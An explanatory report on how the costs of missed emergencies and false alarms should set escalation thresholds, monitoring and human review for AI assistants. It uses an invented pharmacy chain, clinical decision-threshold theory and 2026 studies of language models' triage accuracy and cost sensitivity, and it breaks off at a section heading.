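# How the cost of different errors shapes monitoring, review and human oversight of AI assistants

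## The two kinds of error and what each one costs

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. Shops, banks and health services now use assistants for enquiries that staff used to handle by phone or at a counter. To limit the damage from the assistants' mistakes, operators hand some conversations to a human, check the system at intervals and have people read some of its answers. This oversight takes money and attention, and how much an operator should provide depends on the harm the mistakes can do, which even for a single assistant can range from a nuisance to a death.

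Pharmacies show the range well because people bring them both trivial and grave questions. Lumistry (2026), an American supplier of pharmacy phone systems, advertises a voice assistant that answers questions about opening hours, takes refill requests and transfers callers to staff. The Canadian retailer Loblaw, which owns the Shoppers Drug Mart pharmacies, launched a chatbot in September 2026 that answers health questions and also finds nearby pharmacies. Loblaw counted more than 100,000 questions to the chatbot in its first week, according to The Canadian Press' *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026).

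The running example from here on is an invented pharmacy chain whose assistant holds 100,000 conversations a day. In 100 of them, the user describes a medical emergency. These figures are also invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

A customer asks an AI assistant whether her branch opens on the public holiday. The assistant has no holiday hours for that branch and should pass the question to staff, but it gives the usual hours, so she drives there and finds it closed. Another customer asks which antacid to buy for a pressure in his chest that spreads down his left arm, and the assistant recommends one. These errors have the same form, because in both cases the assistant gives only its own answer when the customer needs other help.

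### Four outcomes and a ratio

Escalation means passing a conversation to a human, or directing the user to urgent help such as an ambulance. A miss, or false negative, is a case that needed escalation and did not get it. A false alarm, or false positive, is a case that the assistant escalated without need. The base rate is the share of all conversations that really are of the serious kind. If "serious" means a medical emergency, the base rate in the example is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%, and every conversation ends in one of four ways:

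| | Emergency (100 a day) | No emergency (99,900 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant escalates** | Correct escalation | False alarm: someone spends time on a user who did not need it |
| **Assistant does not escalate** | Miss: the user goes without urgent help | Correct routine answer |

With a base rate this low, the share of conversations that the assistant handles correctly is almost useless as a measure. An assistant that never escalated anything would score 99.9% and miss every emergency. Suppose a more cautious version catches 95 of the 100 emergencies but also escalates 1% of the harmless conversations. It makes 5 misses and 999 false alarms, about ten times as many errors as the assistant that never escalates. Most people would still prefer it because they judge a miss to be much worse than a false alarm. Avoiding 95 misses is worth 999 false alarms only if one miss is at least 10.5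 times as bad as one false alarm.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, call this figure the cost ratio. In emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, it is the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of an unnecessary referral. The ratio determines how probable an emergency must be before escalation is worthwhile. They argue that no single ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public payer may all reasonably want different ones. Any pattern of escalating some cases and not others implies a ratio, even if nobody states it.

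An error cost is the loss from an error compared with the right decision in the same case, whoever bears it. For example, some people with heart attacks die even after a prompt ambulance call, so the cost of missing a heart attack includes only the harm that a prompt call would have prevented.

The accounting goes wrong easily, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows with a table of costs that came with a set of German loan applications. The table puts the cost of refusing a good borrower at 1 (the lost profit), the cost of lending to a bad one at 5 (the lost principal) and the cost of either right decision at 0. Now take a bank with four applicants, one for each outcome. It earns 1, loses 5 and ends the day 4 down. A bank that lends to four good borrowers ends 4 up. The two banks are 8 apart, yet the table makes the gap 6. Elkan's diagnosis is that the table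 mixes baselines, since a refused applicant brings the bank the same cash whether he would have repaid or not. The figures do still work as error costs, because they compare two decisions about the same applicant, and a decision needs nothing more. They just do not add up to a profit-and-loss account. (The missing 2 comes from the first bank having worse applicants, which was no error of its own.)

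Elkan also requires that an error cost more than the right decision would have. An operator can break this condition without noticing. If the pharmacy chain sends escalated conversations to an inbox that staff open the next morning, a customer having a heart attack fares about as badly as if the assistant had overlooked it. Escalation then brings false alarms and no benefit, and by Elkan's reasoning the best policy is never to escalate. A better detector would not help this chain unless someone read the inbox promptly.

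False alarms also do harm, some of it to people who never used the assistant. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, a test of how language models advise patients, point out that over-triage (rating a case as more urgent than it is) adds avoidable demand to emergency departments, where crowding goes along with delayed care and worse outcomes. They also cite research on alert fatigue, the tendency of clinicians to override warnings when most are of little value. At 999 false alarms to 95 real emergencies, the chain's pharmacists would open more than ten harmless conversations for each real emergency, and a tired pharmacist may skim the real one. Under-triage, the opposite mistake, delays care that a patient needs.

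Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes both errors seriously in its published guidelines. It counts excessive warnings and poor, overcautious answers to medical questions as failures. It also says Claude should by default refer users to emergency services when life is at risk, whatever the deploying business has instructed. So even if a chain restricted such an assistant to shop matters, the assistant should still tell the man with chest pressure to call an ambulance.

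### What severity leaves out

Ranking errors by the worst harm they could cause rightly puts an error about chest pain above one about opening hours, but it gives an operator little idea of how fast to act or where to look. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists likelihood, scale, duration and the populations affected among the factors the company weighs. For an assistant that serves the public, it also matters whether someone can undo the harm, how quickly it sets in, who bears it, and whether anyone would notice the error.

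Reversibility and speed are hard to separate, because many harms are reversible only for a while. For example, emergency departments can safely manage most patients who arrive early after a single overdose of paracetamol, the painkiller also called acetaminophen, according to *Pattern of Paracetamol Poisoning*, a review of intensive-care patients with liver injury from the drug. People who arrive late, or who took too much repeatedly over several hours, can develop acute liver injury even when given the effective antidote. A wrong answer about paracetamol may therefore do little harm if a pharmacist corrects it within the hour, but a correction two days later may come too late.

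An operator will try harder to prevent errors when it bears the losses itself. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank decides whether to approve a payment and bears the loss from either error, including liability for any fraud it approves. In his figures, stopping a fraud is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and an approved honest payment earns 2% of its value. For a $50 payment, a missed fraud therefore costs $70 and a false alarm $21. For a $5,000 payment, the costs are $5,020 and $120, so the ratio between the errors rises from about 3 to about 42 within a single type of transaction. A pharmacy chain, by contrast, pays the staff who answer false alarms, while most of the loss from a missed heart attack falls on the user and his family. An operator that counted only its own losses would escalate too little, so error cost has to include losses that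 other people bear.

Serious errors can also be harder to notice. The woman at the locked door knows at once that the assistant was wrong, and she may well complain. Patient.info's *Paracetamol overdose* warns that there may be no symptoms for the first day after an overdose, so a user who acted on a bad answer has no reason to suspect it. The man with chest pressure may never connect his heart attack with a chat about antacids. Complaints therefore give an operator a fair picture of the assistant's minor errors but a very poor picture of its serious ones.

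### One-off misses and lasting faults

A miss can be limited to one conversation, for example because the user phrased something oddly and the model's output varies a little from run to run. It can also come from a fault in the system, which will cause the same miss in every similar conversation until someone finds and fixes it.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a small measurement relevant to the difference. At 135 points in patients' cases, a decision model called Jev was asked, in two formats, whether it had enough information to recommend care. Repeating an identical request changed 2 of the 135 decisions in one format and 1 in the other. Rewording the question changed 17 and 15. This is one model in one short study, and a changed decision is not always a wrong one. Still, random variation changed about 1% of the decisions, while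 an edit to the instructions changed more than 10%. A developer might make such an edit routinely, and it would affect every later conversation.

Replacing the model can have the same effect. Yamin and colleagues found that the default trade-off between misses and false alarms differs considerably between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model. If a chain's supplier switches models, the trade-off may change overnight without the chain choosing it, and no error message will appear.

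Suppose the chain's assistant misses 5 emergencies on an ordinary day. After an update, it stops escalating messages from users who, like the man with the antacids, ask for a product instead of describing an illness. This adds 20 misses a day. If someone finds the fault the same evening, it causes 20 extra misses. If finding it takes 30 days, it causes 600. Over that month, the share of correctly handled conversations falls by 0.02 percentage points, which nobody will see on a chart. The total harm from a lasting fault is the number of extra errors a day, times the harm from each, times the days until repair. The operator has the most control over the number of days.

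Minor errors can also add up this way. Wrong holiday hours might send 2,000 customers to a closed shop, but the first fifty will have complained by 10 a.m.

A reviewer often cannot tell from a single transcript which kind of miss occurred. The practical test is to run similar messages through the assistant and see whether it fails on those too.

### "Can I take two more of these tablets?"

Unlike the earlier examples, the question about the tablets is hard to sort, because someone with a mild headache and someone who has taken an overdose could ask it in the same words.

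Suppose the tablets are paracetamol. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* gives the dose for 500 mg tablets as one or two at a time, at least four hours apart, with no more than eight in 24 hours. The right answer depends on details that the question doesn't include. It is yes for a user who took two at breakfast and asks at lunchtime, but no for one who has already had eight since last night. If the tablets are 1 g, two at once is too many. A user who has also been taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol may be over the limit without knowing it.

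Most such slips end well, and the NHS page describes one extra dose as unlikely to cause problems. *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* (Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that American poison centres received 361,402 reports of unintentional medication errors in 2024, of which 46, or about one in 7,900, were fatal. Those reports cover all medicines, but only errors that somebody chose to call about. Some deaths do involve the kind of mistake that the tablet question may conceal. Among 745 deaths after errors outside healthcare facilities that led to hospital admission between 2000 and 2024, Nuguri and colleagues traced 82 to doses taken too close together and 29 to two products with the same ingredient.

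An assistant that looks for signs of distress or suicidal intent as a safeguard would miss much of the danger from paracetamol. Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, studied 24,092 hospital admissions in New South Wales and found liver injury in 6.1% of the accidental poisonings, against 1.5% of the intentional ones. Part of the gap may arise because people with mild accidental poisonings never go to hospital. But the typical accidental patient does look like someone who would ask a pharmacy an innocent question. In *Presentations Related to Acute Paracetamol Intoxication in an Urban Emergency Department*, a Swiss study, 35 of 38 accidental patients had taken the drug for pain such as headache or toothache. Their median intake was 8.2 g a day, about twice the NHS limit, and 71% arrived more than a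 day after their first excessive dose.

The two-by-two table still applies to this case, but its columns sort users by their actual condition, which the message may not reveal. "Yes" is a miss if the user has already had eight tablets, and "go to hospital now" is a false alarm if he has had two. The case also adds a third possible action, which is to ask for the missing information. Hua and colleagues count such a request as a correct answer in its own right, and they found that models which should have asked often went straight to advice. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), another test of health assistants, gives credit for triage only when the assistant asks its questions before it acts, so "yes, but see a doctor if you feel unwell" would earn none. Unclear cases are common, at least among conversations that touch on emergencies. Of 453 such conversations that You and colleagues analysed, physicians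 had classed 180 as emergencies only under certain conditions, a larger group than either the clear emergencies or the clearly harmless conversations.

A question delays the headache sufferer by a few seconds, and an assistant that asks about everything will drive some users away before they answer. But here, asking which tablets they have taken and how many since yesterday can separate most of the harmless cases from the dangerous ones.

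Error costs govern three decisions that the operator of an assistant like this one has to make. The first is when to escalate. For the tablet question, that means deciding how likely an overdose must be before the assistant stops answering and sends the user to a pharmacist or urgent care. The second is how often to check the system and how many conversations to read, since a lasting fault causes more misses each day it goes unnoticed. The third is who reviews a conversation, and how soon. A pharmacist who reads the transcripts the next morning can still help many of the people who took too many tablets, but the man who asked about antacids needed the right answer during the conversation.

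## How error costs set the threshold for escalation

An assistant can usually only estimate the probability that a user is in danger, so it will sometimes escalate a harmless conversation and sometimes miss an emergency. The costs of those two errors determine how high the probability must be before the assistant should escalate.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that a conversation is an emergency, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. These costs count only errors, so a correct decision has a cost of zero.

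If the assistant escalates, it makes an error only when there is no emergency, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost, meaning the average over many similar conversations, is (1 − p) × C_FA. If the assistant does not escalate, it makes an error only when there is an emergency, and the expected cost is p × C_miss. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss.

Adding p × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA < p × (C_FA + C_miss). Dividing by the bracket gives the rule, which is to escalate when

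p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. It depends only on the ratio between the costs. If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + R).

If an assistant needlessly passes the customer's question about holiday hours to staff, it wastes 5 minutes of somebody's time. If it gives her the wrong hours, it wastes 10 minutes more than passing the question on would have. It should therefore escalate when the chance that its answer is wrong is above 5 / (5 + 10), or one third. An assistant that is 75% sure of the hours should give them, because its 25% chance of being wrong is below that threshold.

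Now suppose that an unnecessary trip to hospital costs $500 in money, time and worry, and that a missed emergency costs $500,000, mostly in harm to the user. The threshold falls to 500 / 500,500, or about 0.1%. Even if the assistant estimates a 99% chance that the man with chest pressure has indigestion, it should still send him for urgent help, because the remaining 1% chance of an emergency is about ten times the threshold.

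In the pharmacy example, the 0.1% threshold is also the base rate of emergencies. An assistant that learned nothing from the messages would give every conversation that same 0.1% probability, and its two options would cost almost the same. Escalating everything would cost 99,900 × $500, or $49.95 million a day, and escalating nothing would cost 100 × $500,000, or $50 million. Reading the messages lets the assistant tell conversations apart, putting a question about opening hours far below the threshold and a description of chest pressure far above it. The version that catches 95 emergencies and raises 999 false alarms costs about $3 million a day.

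The threshold is the lowest probability of a real emergency at which a conversation is worth escalating, and the typical escalated conversation is well above it. If the threshold is 0.1%, borderline conversations include about 1,000 false alarms for each real emergency, but escalated conversations as a whole may include only ten false alarms for each real one.

### The rule in medicine and machine learning

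Medicine had a version of this rule decades before anyone applied it to chatbots. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the answer as treating when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off treatment leaves a healthy one. B is the cost of a miss and H the cost of a false alarm, so this is the same formula as the escalation threshold.

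Pauker and Kassirer also allowed the doctor to order a test first, which splits the threshold in two. The doctor should do nothing below a "testing" threshold, treat at once above a "test-treatment" threshold, and order the test between them, where it is worth doing. For the customer who wants to take two more tablets, the test is to ask what she has already taken.

Suppose that asking costs $1 in delay and lost users, that the user's reply reveals 95% of overdoses and clears 95% of harmless cases, and that the error costs are again $500 and $500,000. If p is the chance of an overdose, the expected cost of asking is 1 + 0.05 × p × 500,000 + 0.05 × (1 − p) × 500. This is lower than the expected cost of just answering when p is above about 0.0055% (1 in 18,000), and lower than that of escalating at once when p is below about 1.9% (1 in 54). Because asking costs so little, the assistant should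 ask across the wide range between these thresholds.

According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, the model was never widely used in clinics, partly because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones doctors acted on. They suggest that doctors sometimes misapplied it, and that the original version left out how the individual patient weighs harm against benefit. In their revised formula, doubling the weight a patient gives to the harm of treatment doubles the threshold.

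They also warn against counting an outcome twice, which an operator could easily do. If the chain defines an emergency as a case that ends in death, p already includes the chance of dying, so the cost must be that of a death, not an average over everyone with the same symptoms.

Elkan derived the same threshold for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Under this threshold, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. He advised training the program to estimate probabilities from the data as they are, then applying the threshold as a separate calculation. Many developers instead changed the mix of training examples to make the program more cautious, which he argued has little effect on the standard methods he examined.

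The same rule can be derived for a machine that may decline to answer. Chow (1970) worked out the best policy for such a machine in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the machine should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. This cost applies to every case handed over, including cases the machine would have got wrong. In the holiday example, handing over always costs 5 minutes and a wrong answer costs 15 minutes in total, so the assistant should abstain when its chance of error exceeds 5/15, which is the same one-third threshold as before.

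A fixed cost of abstaining assumes that whoever receives the case will handle it equally well each time. Later work on "learning to defer", which *UtilityBench* (2026) summarises, also accounts for the expert's performance. If the chain's staff recognised only 80% of the emergencies passed to them, escalating an emergency would prevent $400,000 of loss on average instead of $500,000, and the threshold would rise from 0.10% to about 0.12%. The bigger loss would come from the 20% of escalated emergencies that staff missed, and changing the threshold could not prevent it.

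### More than two levels of urgency

A pharmacy assistant can, for example, call an ambulance, suggest a same-day doctor's appointment or continue the chat. With several options, the operator needs to assign a cost to each combination of what the user needs and what the assistant recommends.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) gives such a table for triage in Nigerian primary health centres, where staff can treat a patient on the spot, refer the patient the same day or refer immediately. Gabriel and Olawuyi call the costs illustrative. They work for Iyawo Health, which runs a triage platform in such centres.

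| What the patient needs | Cost of "treat here" | Cost of "refer today" | Cost of "refer now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The rule is still to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of needing only local treatment, a 2% chance of needing referral today and an 8% chance of needing it now:

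- Treat here: 0.02 × 5 + 0.08 × 20 = 1.70
- Refer today: 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 8 = 1.54
- Refer now: 0.90 × 3 + 0.02 × 2 = 2.74

The best choice is to refer the patient today, although there is only a 2% chance that this is exactly what the patient needs. Referring today is a hedge because the loss is small if the patient is well, and it avoids more than half the loss if the patient is in danger. If the 2% stays fixed, treating locally is best when the chance of an emergency is below about 6.8%, referring today is best from there to 20%, and referring now is best above that.

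The case for the hedge depends on the 8 in the bottom row, which implies that a same-day referral prevents 12 of the 20 points of harm. Gabriel and Olawuyi themselves expect such a delay to be fatal in bacterial meningitis, so for that disease the 8 should be close to 20. If it were 18, referring today would have an expected cost of 2.34, compared with 1.70 for treating locally. The patient with an 8% chance of an emergency would then stay at the health centre, which seems wrong for meningitis. The 20 is probably too low. If the only choice were between treating here and referring now, costs of 3 and 20 would put the threshold for referral at 3 / 23, or 13%, about 130 times the threshold in the pharmacy example.

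### Putting lives and false alarms on one scale

Any escalation threshold implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is. Escalating at a probability of 5%, for example, treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people will object that a life and a pharmacist's time have no common scale. Elkan replies in part that costs can measure wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money, but someone still has to decide how much wasted time equals how much illness.

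An operator can, however, set a limit on misses first and then reduce false alarms. Trauma services do this when they decide which injured people should go to a specialist centre. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the American College of Surgeons recommends under-triage (misses) of at most 5% and the Dutch Health Care Institute at most 10%. The College accepts over-triage (false alarms) of up to 35%. Some publications, including *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems*, still give 50%, which matches the upper end of the range the College recommended before it tightened its targets in 2014.

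Targets for triage errors are hard to meet. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, a Korean study, cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and over-triage from 19% to 79%. The Taipei study reports that no trauma system that includes all hospitals in a region meets the under-triage limits while keeping over-triage acceptable.

Each change to the criteria for raising an alarm trades false alarms against missed cases at some rate. A Swiss trauma centre calculated two such trades in *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*. If it stopped raising the alarm for car and truck passengers based on the type of accident alone, it would avoid 257 unnecessary alarms and miss 8 additional severe injuries, or about 32 alarms avoided per miss. If it required deeper unconsciousness before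 raising the alarm, it would avoid 28 alarms and miss 9 additional injuries, or about 3 per miss. A hospital that makes the first change but refuses the second is treating a miss as between 3 and 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

The pharmacy chain could adopt the 5% cap, which would allow it 5 missed emergencies a day. It could not adopt the 35% figure if that means the share of escalations that prove unnecessary, because with 95 real emergencies caught, it could raise only 51 false alarms among 99,900 harmless conversations. The same target is far easier to meet in trauma care, where a large share of patients are badly hurt.

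A cap also requires the operator to know how many cases it misses. *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients* found that 26% of patients treated at major Swiss trauma centres had first gone to a regional hospital. The true rate of under-triage may be higher, because the study did not cover patients who never left the regional hospitals. Similarly, a chatbot operator that relies on complaints cannot count the missed cases that nobody complains about.

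### When nobody knows the exact costs

The $500,000 cost of a missed emergency is a guess, and someone else might defend $50,000 or $5 million. The guess matters only if a different one would change the decision. Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, tests this by comparing policies over a range of thresholds.

For each threshold t, the analyst calculates a policy's net benefit, which is the number of emergencies caught minus the number of false alarms multiplied by t / (1 − t). The multiplier is the cost of a false alarm expressed as a fraction of a miss. Suppose the pharmacy chain can choose between a standard version of its assistant, which catches 95 emergencies with 999 false alarms, and a cautious version, which catches 99 with 4,995. These are the net benefits per day:

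| Threshold | Cost of a miss in false alarms | Never escalate | Standard version | Cautious version | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 0 | 94.5 | 96.5 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84.9 | 48.5 | −909 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | −16 | −456 | −11,000 |

A full analysis would also adjust each version's escalation threshold from row to row. The standard version is the best of the four whenever a miss is between about 10.5 and 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Managers who disagree over whether the ratio is 50 or 500 can therefore install it without settling the question. If they believe the ratio is about 1,000, the standard version and the next best are nearly tied, and they should work on refining the estimate or getting a better detector.

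Gabriel and Olawuyi compared policies under three sets of costs instead of a continuous range, and a different policy had the lowest cost under each. When a missed emergency cost 50 and over-escalation cost little, the best policy was to refer every patient immediately. The test favored that policy because half of the 200 invented cases were emergencies. Their reported ranking under the costs in the table above is also doubtful. They give the top-ranked model an average cost of 1.86 per patient, but by that table, referring everyone immediately would cost (40 × 3 + 60 × 2) / 200, or 1.20.

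### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule also needs a calibrated detector, meaning that about 1% of the conversations it rates at 1% really are emergencies. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold cannot guarantee the intended error rates when probabilities are overconfident or otherwise badly calibrated. Chow's rule has the same weakness, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each category as a partial remedy.

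One common cause is a detector trained on an unrealistic mix of cases. Emergencies are rare, so a developer may make them up to half of the training examples. Elkan shows how to convert the resulting probabilities to the real base rate, provided that emergencies and harmless cases each look the same in training as in real use. In the pharmacy example, the conversion multiplies the odds of an emergency by 100 / 99,900. A message rated at 90% then has about a 0.9% chance of being an emergency, and one rated at 50% has a 0.1% chance. An operator that skipped this step and escalated everything rated above 0.1% would overwhelm its staff with harmless conversations.

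Some detectors rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. Elkan recommends finding a substitute threshold for these detectors by experiment. The chain could run the detector on conversations with known outcomes and lower the threshold until the detector catches enough of the emergencies.

Checking calibration at very low probabilities takes a lot of data. If a detector gives each of 10,000 conversations a 0.1% chance of being an emergency, about 10 should be emergencies. If only 5 are, the detector may be overestimating the danger by a factor of two, but even with a perfectly calibrated detector, there would be 5 or fewer about one time in fifteen.

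### Whether language models obey stated costs

Instead of calculating an escalation threshold, an operator could tell the model in its instructions that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), led from Johns Hopkins University, tested whether models act on such a statement. They used four models whose internal workings can be inspected: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion.

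The test used public medical records of 768 women, which showed who developed diabetes within five years. For each woman, the model read eight facts, such as her age and blood glucose, and rated her risk with a single word, HIGH or LOW. The instructions also stated how costly a miss was relative to a false alarm, using 11 ratios from 20:1 to 1:20. Liu and colleagues expressed each ratio in an original wording and two paraphrases. They measured how strongly the model leaned towards each word, so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer.

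If misses become more costly, the model should lean further towards HIGH, and if false alarms become more costly, it should lean further towards LOW. The main test raised each cost in turn from 2 times the other to 20 times. A model passed with a given wording if most patients moved in the right direction both times. The first figure in each cell is the share that did so when misses became more costly, and the second is the share when false alarms did:

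| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.9% / 78.6% | 62.4% / 48.7% | 19.8% / 97.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.4% / 85.8% | 74.1% / 22.1% | 0.3% / 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7% / 6.4% | 93.6% / 15.1% | 77.9% / 17.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.9% / 10.7% | 78.8% / 40.8% | 7.6% / 96.5% |

Only 2 of the 12 combinations passed, both of them larger models with the original wording. Guessing each direction at random would pass about 3. In many of the failures, the model responded to the bigger number regardless of which error it described. With the original wording, for example, Qwen-2.5-7B shifted towards HIGH by almost exactly the same amount whichever cost went up.

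The most worrying result came from Qwen-2.5-32B, which had passed with the original wording. Paraphrase B told the model that a missed diagnosis was a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert". When that number rose from 2 to 20, the odds the model gave to HIGH increased for only 2 of the 768 women and fell on average by a factor of about four. An operator who raised the number to make the assistant more careful would have had the opposite effect.

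A second test checked whether the responses rose steadily across all five ratios on each side. The same two combinations did well, with responses in the right order on both sides for 77.7% of patients with Llama-3.1-70B and 84.8% with Qwen-2.5-32B. Qwen-2.5-7B with paraphrase A showed a much weaker tendency in the right direction. In the remaining nine combinations, the share was between 0.1% and 37.8%.

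The count of 2 depends somewhat on which cost ratios one compares. When the ratio rose from 2 to 10 instead of 2 to 20, Llama-3.1-70B also moved in the right directions with both paraphrases. In the main test, it narrowly failed with paraphrase A, reaching 48.7% when a majority was required.

Liu and colleagues also found the missing information in the models' internal activity. A simple statistical test on that activity could recover each woman's risk about as well as conventional prediction programs do, and could identify which error the instructions had described as worse. The models did not reliably combine the two pieces of information, though their activity evidently contained both. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, this analysis is correlational, so it does not establish where the combination fails.

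When the instructions gave no costs, all four models leaned towards HIGH, but to different degrees. Qwen-2.5-7B flagged 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 72% of those who did not, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged 88% and 51%. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues found similar differences between models.

The study is a limited guide to current assistants. It uses one small dataset about the risk of a chronic disease, not conversations about emergencies. The models date from 2024 and had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. The highest ratio was 20, far below the 1,000 in the pharmacy example. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the models' shifts were the right size.

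Newer small models have similar trouble. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on decisions from 20 datasets and judged them by the same threshold formula. The models often made decisions that were inconsistent with the probabilities they had just stated. They also changed those probabilities when the instructions mentioned costs, although the evidence was the same. Extra training on the rule helped considerably, even in subject areas left out of the training. Citing earlier evaluations, the paper describes the largest current models as imperfect but fairly coherent on such tasks. A chain that runs a small model on its own computers to save money or protect patient data therefore has more reason to worry than one that rents a leading model.

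Capable models can still ignore a penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models either answer a difficult exam question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points, depending on the penalty being tested. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, kept answering almost every question, even when instructed to use their confidence to decide. Abstaining from an exam question is not quite the same as referring a patient, but the decision has the same structure.

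Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. Elkan had advised much the same for classifiers. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, and all ten models they list improved. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining every time, because they were too confident in their wrong answers for a correct threshold to make up for it. An operator can apply the threshold in the same way with a few lines of ordinary software, which should ask the model for the probability before any mention of costs, given what Yamin and Fernandes's group found.

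## How often AI assistants misjudge medical emergencies

An escalation threshold works only if the assistant can tell emergencies from minor complaints. Researchers mostly test this with vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. Clinicians usually decide in advance how urgently each patient needs care, and the researchers compare the assistant's advice with the clinicians' judgment.

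In tests published in 2026, assistants missed anywhere from none to more than half of the emergencies. For the pharmacy chain, with its 100 emergencies a day, that could mean anywhere from zero to more than 50 missed each day. Much of the variation comes from which emergencies were tested, which model was used, and what answer format it had to follow.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and describe the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

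The researchers gave ChatGPT Health each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether an obstacle such as poor insurance made it harder to get care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency each time, for a total of 960 responses.

Three physicians had set the correct levels. For half the vignettes they accepted only one level, and for the other half they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the vignettes with one right answer:

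| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It overstated the urgency in 83 of its 128 responses to non-urgent cases (65%), usually by one level, but sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

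The figures 35% and 48% in the paper's abstract are the shares of minor complaints and emergencies that ChatGPT Health got right, but they are easy to misread because they appear next to the word "failures". Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a news item for clinicians, treats them as error rates. The mistake makes little difference for emergencies, where the error rate was 52% rather than 48%, but it makes over-triage of minor complaints look about half as common as it was, at 35% rather than 65%.

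The 52% also rests on only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test, Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 responses. Pooling all six illnesses would give a miss rate of 17%, but that figure means little either, because nobody chose the six to match what users ask about.

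Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The asthma patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then discounted it because he was "still speaking in full sentences". A pharmacy assistant could easily encounter this patient, who might ask only where to buy another inhaler.

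### Reassuring friends, blood tests and suicide alerts

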